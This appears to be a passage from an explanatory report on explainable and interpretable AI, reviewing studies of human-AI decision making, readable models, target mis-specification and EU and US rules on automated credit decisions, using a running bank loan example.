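Many early studies reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in these studies the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one experiment on loan defaults, people working with the model scored 0.68 on a scale where unaided people scored 0 and the model alone scored 1. The explanations might have improved people's judgement, or only persuaded them to follow a model that was more accurate than they were.

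Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Some worked alone, and some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions. Each group had about 100 people.

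On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and people who also saw highlighted words reached 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. Results were similar on the other tasks, and explanations written by an expert did no better. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the loan arithmetic.

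People still liked the explanations. On LSAT questions, 63% of those who saw one type of expert explanation found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences by Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Adding an explanation to the AI's output made no significant difference.

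Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). For example, people classified 81% of bird pictures correctly, an AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If the bank's network is more accurate than its loan officers, having the officers review every decision may make the decisions less accurate, though the bank may have other reasons for involving them.

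The result for explanations compares experiments that differ in many other ways, so it may hide settings in which explanations help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition in which participants learned the correct answers. When participants received explanations but no such feedback, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When participants received both, humans and AI together tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Feedback might teach people which explanations tend to accompany mistakes.

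Combining explanations with feedback is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 24 results combined the two, and none of the studies varied the feedback. Bansal's participants learned the correct answer after every question, and they outperformed both the AI and unaided people whether or not they saw explanations. So a good result in a study that uses both may not be due to the explanations.

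This kind of learning is also difficult in lending, because a borrower may take years to default and the bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Answers that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In their example, an AI claims that a maze has a path to the exit. Without an explanation, people have to trust the claim or search for a path themselves. If the AI highlights a path, they can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have a path to the exit.

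Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation didn't let people do this. People and AI together still did better than either alone in three of these, but they also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, although Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, and the results were already available when they did.

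Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed a related idea, that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and tested it in five maze studies with 731 people. Explanations reduced over-reliance on harder mazes but not on easy ones, where checking an explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also relied less on wrong answers when correct ones earned them more money.

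This could explain many of the earlier failures. If an AI estimates the calories in a meal and explains the estimate by listing the ingredients, checking the list may take as much work as estimating the calories directly.

Banks could force loan officers to think, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject correct advice more often. People in that study did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a bank that chose the system its loan officers preferred might choose badly.

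Loan officers can check some of the information behind an estimate, although no explanation can prove that a borrower will repay. They can look up whether an applicant missed two payments and compare the stated income with a payslip. They could also look at whether past borrowers with similar finances repaid. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and others, one using tabular data and one using text, in which examples of similar cases were the only explanations that improved people's overall performance, while highlighting the important features did not. A few similar borrowers are still weak evidence, especially if the bank can choose which ones to show.

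### Arguments written by language models

Language models can write an argument for an answer instead of listing scores. Trials in 2026 found anything from a large improvement to none.

The best result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used LSAT questions and an AI that got 60% of them right. The table shows how well people did with each of four kinds of help.

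| Help | Correct AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| AI's answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations improved both parts of the formula, giving 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%. This is appropriate reliance, not just greater trust. It also fits the idea that checking matters, because people can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself. But judging by the statistics, each group had only about 20 people, so the true effect could be much smaller.

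*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people follow the AI more but did not improve average accuracy. Reliance on inaccurate predictions rose at least as much as reliance on accurate ones. People who saw only the predictions had some sense of when the AI was wrong, since they followed accurate predictions more often than inaccurate ones.

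*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. When most advice is right, people can improve their score just by accepting more of it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, some of whom were given the evidence behind the AI's answer as well as explanations. Participants who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less were more likely to use the evidence. This is only a correlation, and cautious people may simply prefer evidence. It still suggests that a bank should let loan officers open the payslip as well as read a summary of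 it.

Developers can also train a language model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a system for judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. People who saw only the text were right 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy was between 51.2% and 55.2% with five other kinds of explanation, and 63.8% with the new system's explanations.

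The system learned from a simulator of human decisions. When the researchers built the simulator from a language model's decisions rather than people's, people got only 55.2% right. The language model had got 76.4% right with explanations that left people close to chance, so it was a poor substitute for people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* found more support for using AI in place of human participants. On the data in tables, all 14 models it tested tended to rank the kinds of explanation in the same order as people had. But ranking three options is easier than predicting how much each one helps, and the evidence was clear for only eight of the models.

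### Rewriting one explanation for each reader

If different readers need different explanations, a language model could rewrite the same information for each one. DARPA's managers had hoped for something like this in 2021. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, a system that explains diabetes and stroke predictions to patients, clinicians and data scientists. It starts from a fixed record of the prediction and its SHAP scores. One AI agent plans the explanation for a particular reader, another writes it, and a third compares the text with the record and can send it back for revision up to twice.

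The third agent checks drafts because fluent text can easily misstate the scores. It caught one draft that listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction, when both had pushed the prediction the other way.

The finished texts were less reliable for patients than for professionals. Another language model checked whether the texts matched the SHAP scores on which features had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Agreement was almost perfect in texts for clinicians and data scientists, but about 70% in texts for patients. A much simpler method, a single prompt telling a language model to write for a patient, scored 99%. Some of the shortfall may come from vague wording rather than mistakes. But three other language models, acting as judges, preferred XstrAI's texts for patients to those of every other system, so the judges' preferences are a poor guide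 to faithfulness.

XstrAI also changed the order of the reasons by design. In texts for patients, it moved features a person can change, such as weight, up an average of 0.6 places. At the bank, a similar system might mention debt before missed payments because the applicant can still pay off the debt. This is helpful advice, but it would mislead an applicant who took the first reason for the main one, because in the earlier example missed payments contributed 17.5 points and debt only 12.5.

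Musicco and colleagues asked 15 people, five from each group, to rate the texts on a five-point scale. The patient group gave 4.2 for how well they understood the factors behind the prediction and 3.0 for whether the explanation increased their trust. Clinicians gave 4.7 and 4.1. This is a small survey of impressions, and nobody had to make a decision. The models behind the texts were right in only 68% of diabetes cases and 77% of stroke cases, so it isn't obvious that more trust would be good.

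Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose "Explanatory AI" in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*. It would help professionals see why a recommendation makes sense, whereas ordinary explanation methods describe how the algorithm reached it. A nurse, for example, would get medical reasons for a change of dose instead of a list of SHAP scores. The proposal draws on earlier theory and on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. The paper includes five mock-ups of possible systems, but no test of whether they improve decisions. Meske and colleagues also ask how to keep such explanations faithful and who is responsible when an imperfect one informs an important decision.

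An explanation can sound plausible even if it cites reasons that played no part in the recommendation. Suppose the network recommends refusing a loan mainly because of the applicant's postcode. A language model could attribute the refusal to the applicant's large debt, since debt is a common reason to refuse a loan. The loan officer would probably find this convincing, and the applicant might spend a year paying off the debt only to be refused again.

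Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant when someone has to decide a single case and can check the answer. This is reasonable for the loan officer. If the language model's explanation is that the applicant's job ends in March, the officer can check the contract and act on that fact, even if the network never used it. But faithfulness does matter to an auditor who wants to know whether the network uses postcodes, or to an applicant who wants to dispute the real reason for a refusal.

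For these readers, the bank would have to check both the text and the scores behind it. Software like XstrAI's can compare the two, but a text that matches the SHAP scores perfectly can still mislead, because the scores depend on the comparison group.

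## How do the data and the stakes change what a system needs?

If the bank scored applicants with a model that people could read, it would have no separate explanation to check. Its data mainly determine whether it can do this without losing accuracy. The bank should decide how much accuracy to give up, and what else to require, based on what happens to people when the model is wrong. A streaming service choosing films and a hospital reading brain scans would make different choices from the bank, and lawmakers have started to write such differences into law.

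### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision can seriously affect someone's life, people should build a readable model instead of explaining an opaque one. A post hoc explanation can't match the model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong about one applicant in ten, and nobody knows which applicants those are.

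An explanation that matches a model's outputs can still be wrong about how the model works. According to Rudin, ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores from COMPAS, found that race helped to predict them, and wrongly concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal record in these data, so a formula that includes race could reproduce the scores of a program that never used it. Rudin's objection doesn't affect ProPublica's comparison of false-positive rates, which didn't require knowing how COMPAS works.

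Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If each has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of defendants will have at least one mistake on their forms. CORELS, a program trained on records from Broward County in Florida, produced just three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. On those records, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check them in a minute and object to them, for instance because the first applies only to men.

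Rudin suspects that good readable models are common. A bank's records are finite, so many different models will fit them almost equally well. Rudin calls this collection the *Rashomon set* and expects a large one to contain at least one model that people can read. That is a conjecture, and finding the readable model can take a lot of computing. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

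share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, a fourth rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

A 2018 credit-scoring contest held by FICO provides some support. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it, but Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well on the contest's data. Rudin is not a neutral observer, having led a team that won a prize with such a model, but FICO had chosen the data and had not expected the result.

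The review *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* presents some researchers' objection that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin, however, had worked on many high-stakes problems and had not yet found one that needed a black box. The two positions conflict only where an opaque model gives better results than an interpretable one, and accuracy on past records can be a poor guide to whether it does.

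### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that learned readable rules produced a strange one, that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

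The pattern was real because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers knew several ways to correct what the networks had learned about asthma. They rejected the networks anyway, because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care. The project used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, but in a single weight that the researchers could change.

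Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with an *additive model*. It adds up contributions, like the bank's formula, but each contribution can follow a curve learned from the data instead of a straight line. For the bank, it might be

z = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(missed payments) + f₂₃(debt, missed payments)

Here b is a constant, and the bank converts z into a probability as before. A loan officer can view each of the first three functions as a graph. The officer might see that debt hardly matters up to 15,000 but matters a great deal above that. The last function covers the extra effect of the two features together, and a coloured grid can display it.

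On records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, the additive model reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods. The old networks had beaten logistic regression on these data by about 0.02, so the additive model matched most of that gain. Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients also got care earlier. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said the 1990s network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody had noticed because the readable program had no rule about it.

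A doctor can repair such a graph by flattening or redrawing it. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same care. Removing the asthma pattern would probably make the model look slightly less accurate on those records.

People still need knowledge to use a readable model well. In the apartment experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a formula's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes. A readable model can also be too large to study in full. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, for hospital readmissions, that matched the best opaque method but had 4,456 terms. Nobody would study that many graphs, so they looked at the six largest contributions for each of three patients. Those contributions are exact, unlike LIME's, but a dangerous pattern could go unnoticed in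 the remaining terms.

### Tables, pictures and text

Additive models have also done well on other tables of data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, but compared them only with one another. For predicting a number, additive models and formulas found by automated search usually did best. For sorting cases into two classes, such as "repay" and "default", no method was reliably ahead, and the characteristics of a dataset did little to predict which method would do best, so a bank would have to try several.

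Additive models do less well in *TabArena* (2025), a public ranking of methods for tabular data that uses Elo ratings, as chess does. The best version of a leading additive method is rated 1292, while LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, is rated 1532. That 240-point gap means LightGBM should win on about four datasets in five, but the difference in error is smaller than this suggests. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 14% lower than the additive model's and 8% lower than LightGBM's.

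*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. TabPFN-3, a neural network trained in advance on other tables, was the best at ranking borrowers by risk. It takes in a bank's past loans alongside the new applications and needs no further training. Its average AUC was 0.764, just ahead of 0.750 for the best conventional method, and logistic regression was further behind. In a separate experiment on six of the datasets, with a default rate of 15%, logistic regression reached 0.716 and TabPFN-3 reached 0.783.

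Yet logistic regression was much better at predicting how many borrowers would default overall, with an average bias of only 0.08 percentage points. TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 points on average, so a bank with 1,000 loans would expect about 14 too few defaults. The bank could correct this error afterwards, and it would matter less for ranking applicants than for deciding how much money to hold in reserve. Baesens and colleagues did not test a modern additive model, which might have closed some of the gap in ranking. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes another option, which is to add a few terms from decision trees to logistic regression.

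How much performance a readable model gives up depends on the dataset. *XNNTab* (2025) scores models from 0 to 1 on seven datasets. The best opaque model beat logistic regression by 0.015 on one and by 0.616 on another. The paper's own network, which uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that people can describe, came within 0.064 of the best opaque model on all seven. Those features take more work to understand than a logistic regression's weight for debt, but the result suggests that a large gap may reflect the limits of linear models rather than of readable models in general.

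Pictures are harder than tables because somebody has already chosen meaningful features for a table, whereas a single pixel means nothing by itself. A graph can usefully show how default risk changes with debt, but not how stroke risk changes with the brightness of one pixel. Something, usually a neural network, has to turn the pixels into things people recognise.

Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat. The answer is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards. These networks were roughly as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A person can see which head the network matched, but not how it measured the similarity.

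Another design, the *concept bottleneck*, first estimates named concepts such as "long beak" and then predicts the species from those estimates alone. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that if the network passes on a probability such as 0.731 instead of a yes or no, the decimals can carry other information about the picture. This extra information raises accuracy, but the long beak is no longer the real reason for the answer.

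Designs for text have similar limits. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (2025) presents a system that reads clinical notes, gives each section a score and adds the scores. It performed about as well as conventional language models. A doctor can see that the medication list raised a patient's predicted risk, but nobody can follow how the language model arrived at that section's score.

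*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious attempt, a language model called Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs. The model's output passes through a layer tied to a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a word, and suppress a concept without retraining. The model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The penalty for using this design also stayed small and roughly constant as the models grew. These results are encouraging, but the concept layer makes up only 4% of the model. The rest, which determines which concepts are present, is an ordinary opaque network. A model of this size is also far less capable than the leading ones.

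### Predicting the wrong thing

A model can suit its data and still have the wrong target. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. By industry estimates, such programs scored about 200 million people a year.

At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the extra care. Black patients at that threshold averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, while white patients averaged 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

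The program did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker people cost more. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so their costs understated how much care they needed.

Better explanations would not have corrected this. A faithful explanation of a low score might have cited low past spending, which is a good reason to expect low costs. At most, it could have prompted someone to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. Greater robustness would not have helped either, because the program already predicted costs about equally well for both groups, and a more robust version would have done the same at other hospitals. An additive model would have shown nothing odd,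 since each graph would have displayed a true relationship with cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with diagnoses and test results, and addressed it by changing what the model predicted. In their experiments, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the program's maker on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

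The bank could make the same kind of mistake by training its model to predict which accounts end up with a debt collector. If one branch calls in collectors after 30 days and another after 90, the first branch's customers will look riskier even if both groups repay equally well.

### A film, a loan and a brain scan

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that machine learning developed through tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements. A mistake in these tasks does little harm, so developers could concentrate on average accuracy. The table compares one such task with the bank's task and with detecting strokes on emergency brain scans.

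| | Film recommender | Loan model | Stroke detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad mistake | A wasted evening | A refusal that costs someone a home, or a loan they can't repay | Death or lasting disability |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, by choosing another film | Partly, if someone notices in time | Often not |
| Time to decide | No deadline that matters | Hours or days | Minutes |
| Who can review it? | The viewer | A loan officer, and later a complaints team | A radiologist, if one is free |
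| Main priorities | Good suggestions on average, and privacy | Correct records, accurate reasons, equal treatment and a working appeal | Proven accuracy on local patients, few false alarms, and a warning when a scan is unusual |

The film service hardly needs to explain its suggestions, because viewers can judge a film by watching ten minutes of it. Its worst lasting harm might come from a leak of viewing histories, which can reveal a lot about people. It therefore has more reason to spend money on privacy than on explanations. A service that chose videos for young children would have different needs.

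Explanations matter more at the bank because applicants can use them to get errors corrected. The applicant may be the only person who knows that a missed payment on file belongs to somebody else, and there is time to fix the record. The data are also in a table, so a readable model is realistic. If it ranks applicants slightly less well, the bank has to weigh that against the errors that applicants and loan officers can catch by reading it.

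A stroke patient has no time to appeal a detector's result, so the hospital has to know before the emergency that the detector works on its own scanners and patients. A model can fail badly when it moves between hospitals, as Epic's sepsis model did. During the emergency, a marked area on the scan is more useful than a list of scores because a radiologist can look at it. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) similarly suggest in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that robots in nuclear plants may need to give shorter explanations in an emergency so that operators don't lose time. Investigators can ask for the details later. False alarms in wearable heart monitors can also lead to unnecessary treatment, so Mamun and colleagues stress keeping them to a minimum.

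The stakes also affect where to draw the line between yes and no. Suppose a missed stroke does harm M and a needless check does harm F. If p is the probability of a stroke, the detector should raise an alarm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless check, the detector should raise an alarm at any probability above 2%. The bank's limit of 25% fits the same formula if a default costs it three times as much as turning away a good borrower. That calculation includes only the bank's losses. If a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant as much as it hurts the bank, counting both doubles the harm of a refusal and raises the limit to 40%, so the applicant with a 35% risk gets the loan. Counting the harm that a default does to the borrower would bring the limit back down. Even with a more accurate model, the bank would still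 have to decide whose losses to include.

### How European law sorts systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, follows similar reasoning. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Article 7 sets out the criteria the European Commission must consider before adding a use to the high-risk list. They include the extent of the harm, whether people can easily correct or reverse the outcome, and whether a person can override the system, but not the time available for a decision.

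The Act bans a few uses, places detailed duties on *high-risk* systems, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most of the rest alone. Large general-purpose models have separate rules. The Act normally leaves a film recommender alone, though data protection law still covers the viewing records. The bank's model is high-risk because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The stroke detector is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale.

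Four articles deal most directly with the properties that researchers have been working on.

| Article | Main requirement | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The provider must design the system so that its users can interpret the output, and must describe its accuracy, limits and known risks. | Loan officers know which applicants the estimates are less reliable for. |
| 14, human oversight | People must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against over-reliance, override it and stop it. | A loan officer can reject a 35% estimate after checking a payslip. |
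| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system must perform at an appropriate level throughout its life and resist attacks such as adversarial examples. | The bank can show how well the model copes with false incomes. |
| 86, explanation | People can ask about the system's role in a decision that significantly harms them, and about the main elements of that decision. | A refused applicant learns how the estimate affected the refusal. |

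Article 13 serves the bank and its loan officers, and Article 86 serves the applicant, but neither requires a readable model. The EU did not adopt Rudin's earlier proposal to forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. It also did not adopt a milder version, which would make sellers of black boxes report how accurate readable alternatives are.

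Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no single figure, so the level required can vary with the stakes even among high-risk systems. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation for most of the uses that the Act lists by name, including credit scoring, but not for systems that are high-risk only because they belong to a regulated product. A patient would therefore usually have no right under it to an explanation of the stroke detector's output, although the possible harm is greater than in credit scoring. Article 10 comes closest to addressing the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found, because it requires providers to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure.

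The bank does not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it came into force that July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but depends on the same high-risk classification, so lawyers may disagree about whether applicants can use it before December 2027.

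### Reasons for a refusal

Applicants in Europe already have a right to information under the General Data Protection Regulation. Rudin complained that it was unclear whether an explanation under that law had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU Court of Justice partly answered this in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found the customer's credit inadequate. The customer wanted to know how the company had reached that result. The court held that people in this position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't just hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. A company that claims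 the information is a trade secret has to show it to a regulator or a court, which will weigh both sides' interests.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal matter. If a bank refused someone because of their postcode, it could not satisfy the court with a plausible explanation about debt. The court also suggested that a company might explain how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. Günther and colleagues found limits to counterfactuals, so such an explanation might satisfy the court but still be an unreliable guide to what the applicant should do next.

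The right covers decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the same court had held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If a loan officer truly makes the decision, the right may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act would still apply, because it covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output.

American law is more specific, and its rules on lending apply whether or not a computer is involved. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that giving more than four is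 unlikely to help the applicant. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders using complex algorithms are not exempt. A lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse credit applications if it can't identify the real reasons for the refusals.

The rules do less to ensure that an applicant can act on the reasons. A lender can write "debt" without saying how much would be acceptable, or even how debt counted against the applicant. The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the principal reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed.

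These methods can give different results even for the bank's three-feature formula. The applicant has an income of 40,000, a debt of 20,000 and two missed payments. Suppose applicants in general average 60,000, 15,000 and 0.5 missed payments. Compared with them, missed payments count against the applicant by 1.2 points of z, income by 0.6 and debt by 0.25. Now suppose people who only just passed average 41,000, 13,000 and 1.8 missed payments. Compared with them, debt counts against the applicant by 0.35 points, missed payments by 0.16 and income by 0.03. The bank could truthfully name either missed payments or debt as the main reason. The second comparison is probably more useful to someone who wants to get just inside the limit. With a readable formula, the bank avoids doubts about whether the explanation is faithful, but it must still choose what to compare the applicant with, as it would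 with SHAP.

### Uses that the law forbids

EU lawmakers have decided that a few uses of AI are unacceptable even if the system is explained, tested and supervised. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned, among other things, certain kinds of social scoring and most software that infers the emotions of workers or students. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching the Act's duties for high-risk systems is €15 million or 3%.

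The AI Act's newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Digital Omnibus, which gave the bank more time to meet its duties, added the ban to the Act.

Improving such an app by the usual standards would make it more harmful, because a more accurate one would produce more convincing fakes and a more robust one would work on a wider range of photographs. Like the slurry machine in *A Mulching Proposal*, the app is objectionable because of its purpose.

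A ban works best when lawmakers can clearly describe the purpose they are banning. An app sold for undressing people in photos is easy to recognise. A general image editor has many legitimate uses, but someone may still use it to make the same pictures. Protection then depends on filters that still work when users try to get round them, because the maker can't remove the danger by declaring a better purpose.

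## How is responsible AI put into practice without a universal method?

The filters on an image editor need retesting whenever the editor changes or users find a new way round them. A bank's loan model also needs continued testing, because a recession, a new feature or a privacy fix can invalidate earlier test results. Standards bodies therefore recommend a process rather than a technique. An organisation decides what matters for a particular system, chooses suitable methods, tests the result and keeps checking it. There is a fair amount of evidence that companies adopt parts of such processes, but very little that this reduces harm to people.

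### Two frameworks and some practical advice

NIST's risk management framework divides the work into four functions. Under *govern*, an organisation sets its policies, trains its staff and assigns responsibilities. Under *map*, it describes one system, including its purpose, the people it affects and what could go wrong. Under *measure*, it tests for those risks and records any that it can't measure. Under *manage*, it decides whether to go ahead, deals with the worst risks first and prepares to switch the system off if necessary. Governing continues throughout, and the team can return to mapping if a test result is surprising. Each organisation decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

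ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, covers similar topics, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. It describes a *management system*, meaning the policies, roles and routines that govern how an organisation uses AI. The organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from, and the organisation may leave some out if it explains why in writing. A certificate shows that a bank runs such a system, but not that its loan model is fair or accurate.

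Cresswell advises developers to list the properties that matter before building anything, and to rank them with the help of the model's users and the people it will be used to assess. They should choose a measure for each property and automate the tests where possible. Before adding a method, they should look up its known conflicts and estimate how likely and how serious each one is. After every change, they should rerun all the tests, including those for properties they weren't trying to improve, and use the agreed ranking to settle any conflict. Cresswell offers this as a way to manage trade-offs and accepts that nobody has a complete solution.

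### The loan model from start to finish

The bank might go through the process as follows (the figures are invented). It first decides who is in charge. The head of consumer lending answers for wrongful refusals. The chief risk officer can stop the model at any time without anyone's agreement, and their bonus doesn't depend on how many loans the bank makes. The bank also keeps its old three-feature formula ready, along with enough loan officers to use it, because nobody will stop the model if that also stops lending.

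Next, the bank writes down the model's purpose, which is to estimate the chance that an applicant will fall 90 days behind on payments within two years. It forbids other uses, such as finding customers for loans with punishing late fees. Every branch uses the same 90-day rule, so different collection habits can't distort the target. Because the bank can't tell from its records whether refused applicants would have repaid, it also lends to a random few of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. It keeps these loans small because some of the borrowers will default, which harms them as well as the bank.

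Loan officers, complaints staff and people the bank has refused then help rank the priorities. The refused applicants care most about good borrowers being turned away, while the finance team wants to know how many defaults to expect. The bank puts giving true reasons for refusals first, followed by a limited gap between its two groups, dependable risk estimates, privacy and, last, the ability to rank borrowers by risk. It sets a pass mark for each before seeing any results.

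| Candidate | Exact reasons | Gap between groups in good borrowers refused | Error in predicted default rate | Success of membership inference | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pass mark* | *Yes* | *4 points or less* | *1 point or less* | *55% or less* | *0.73 or more* |
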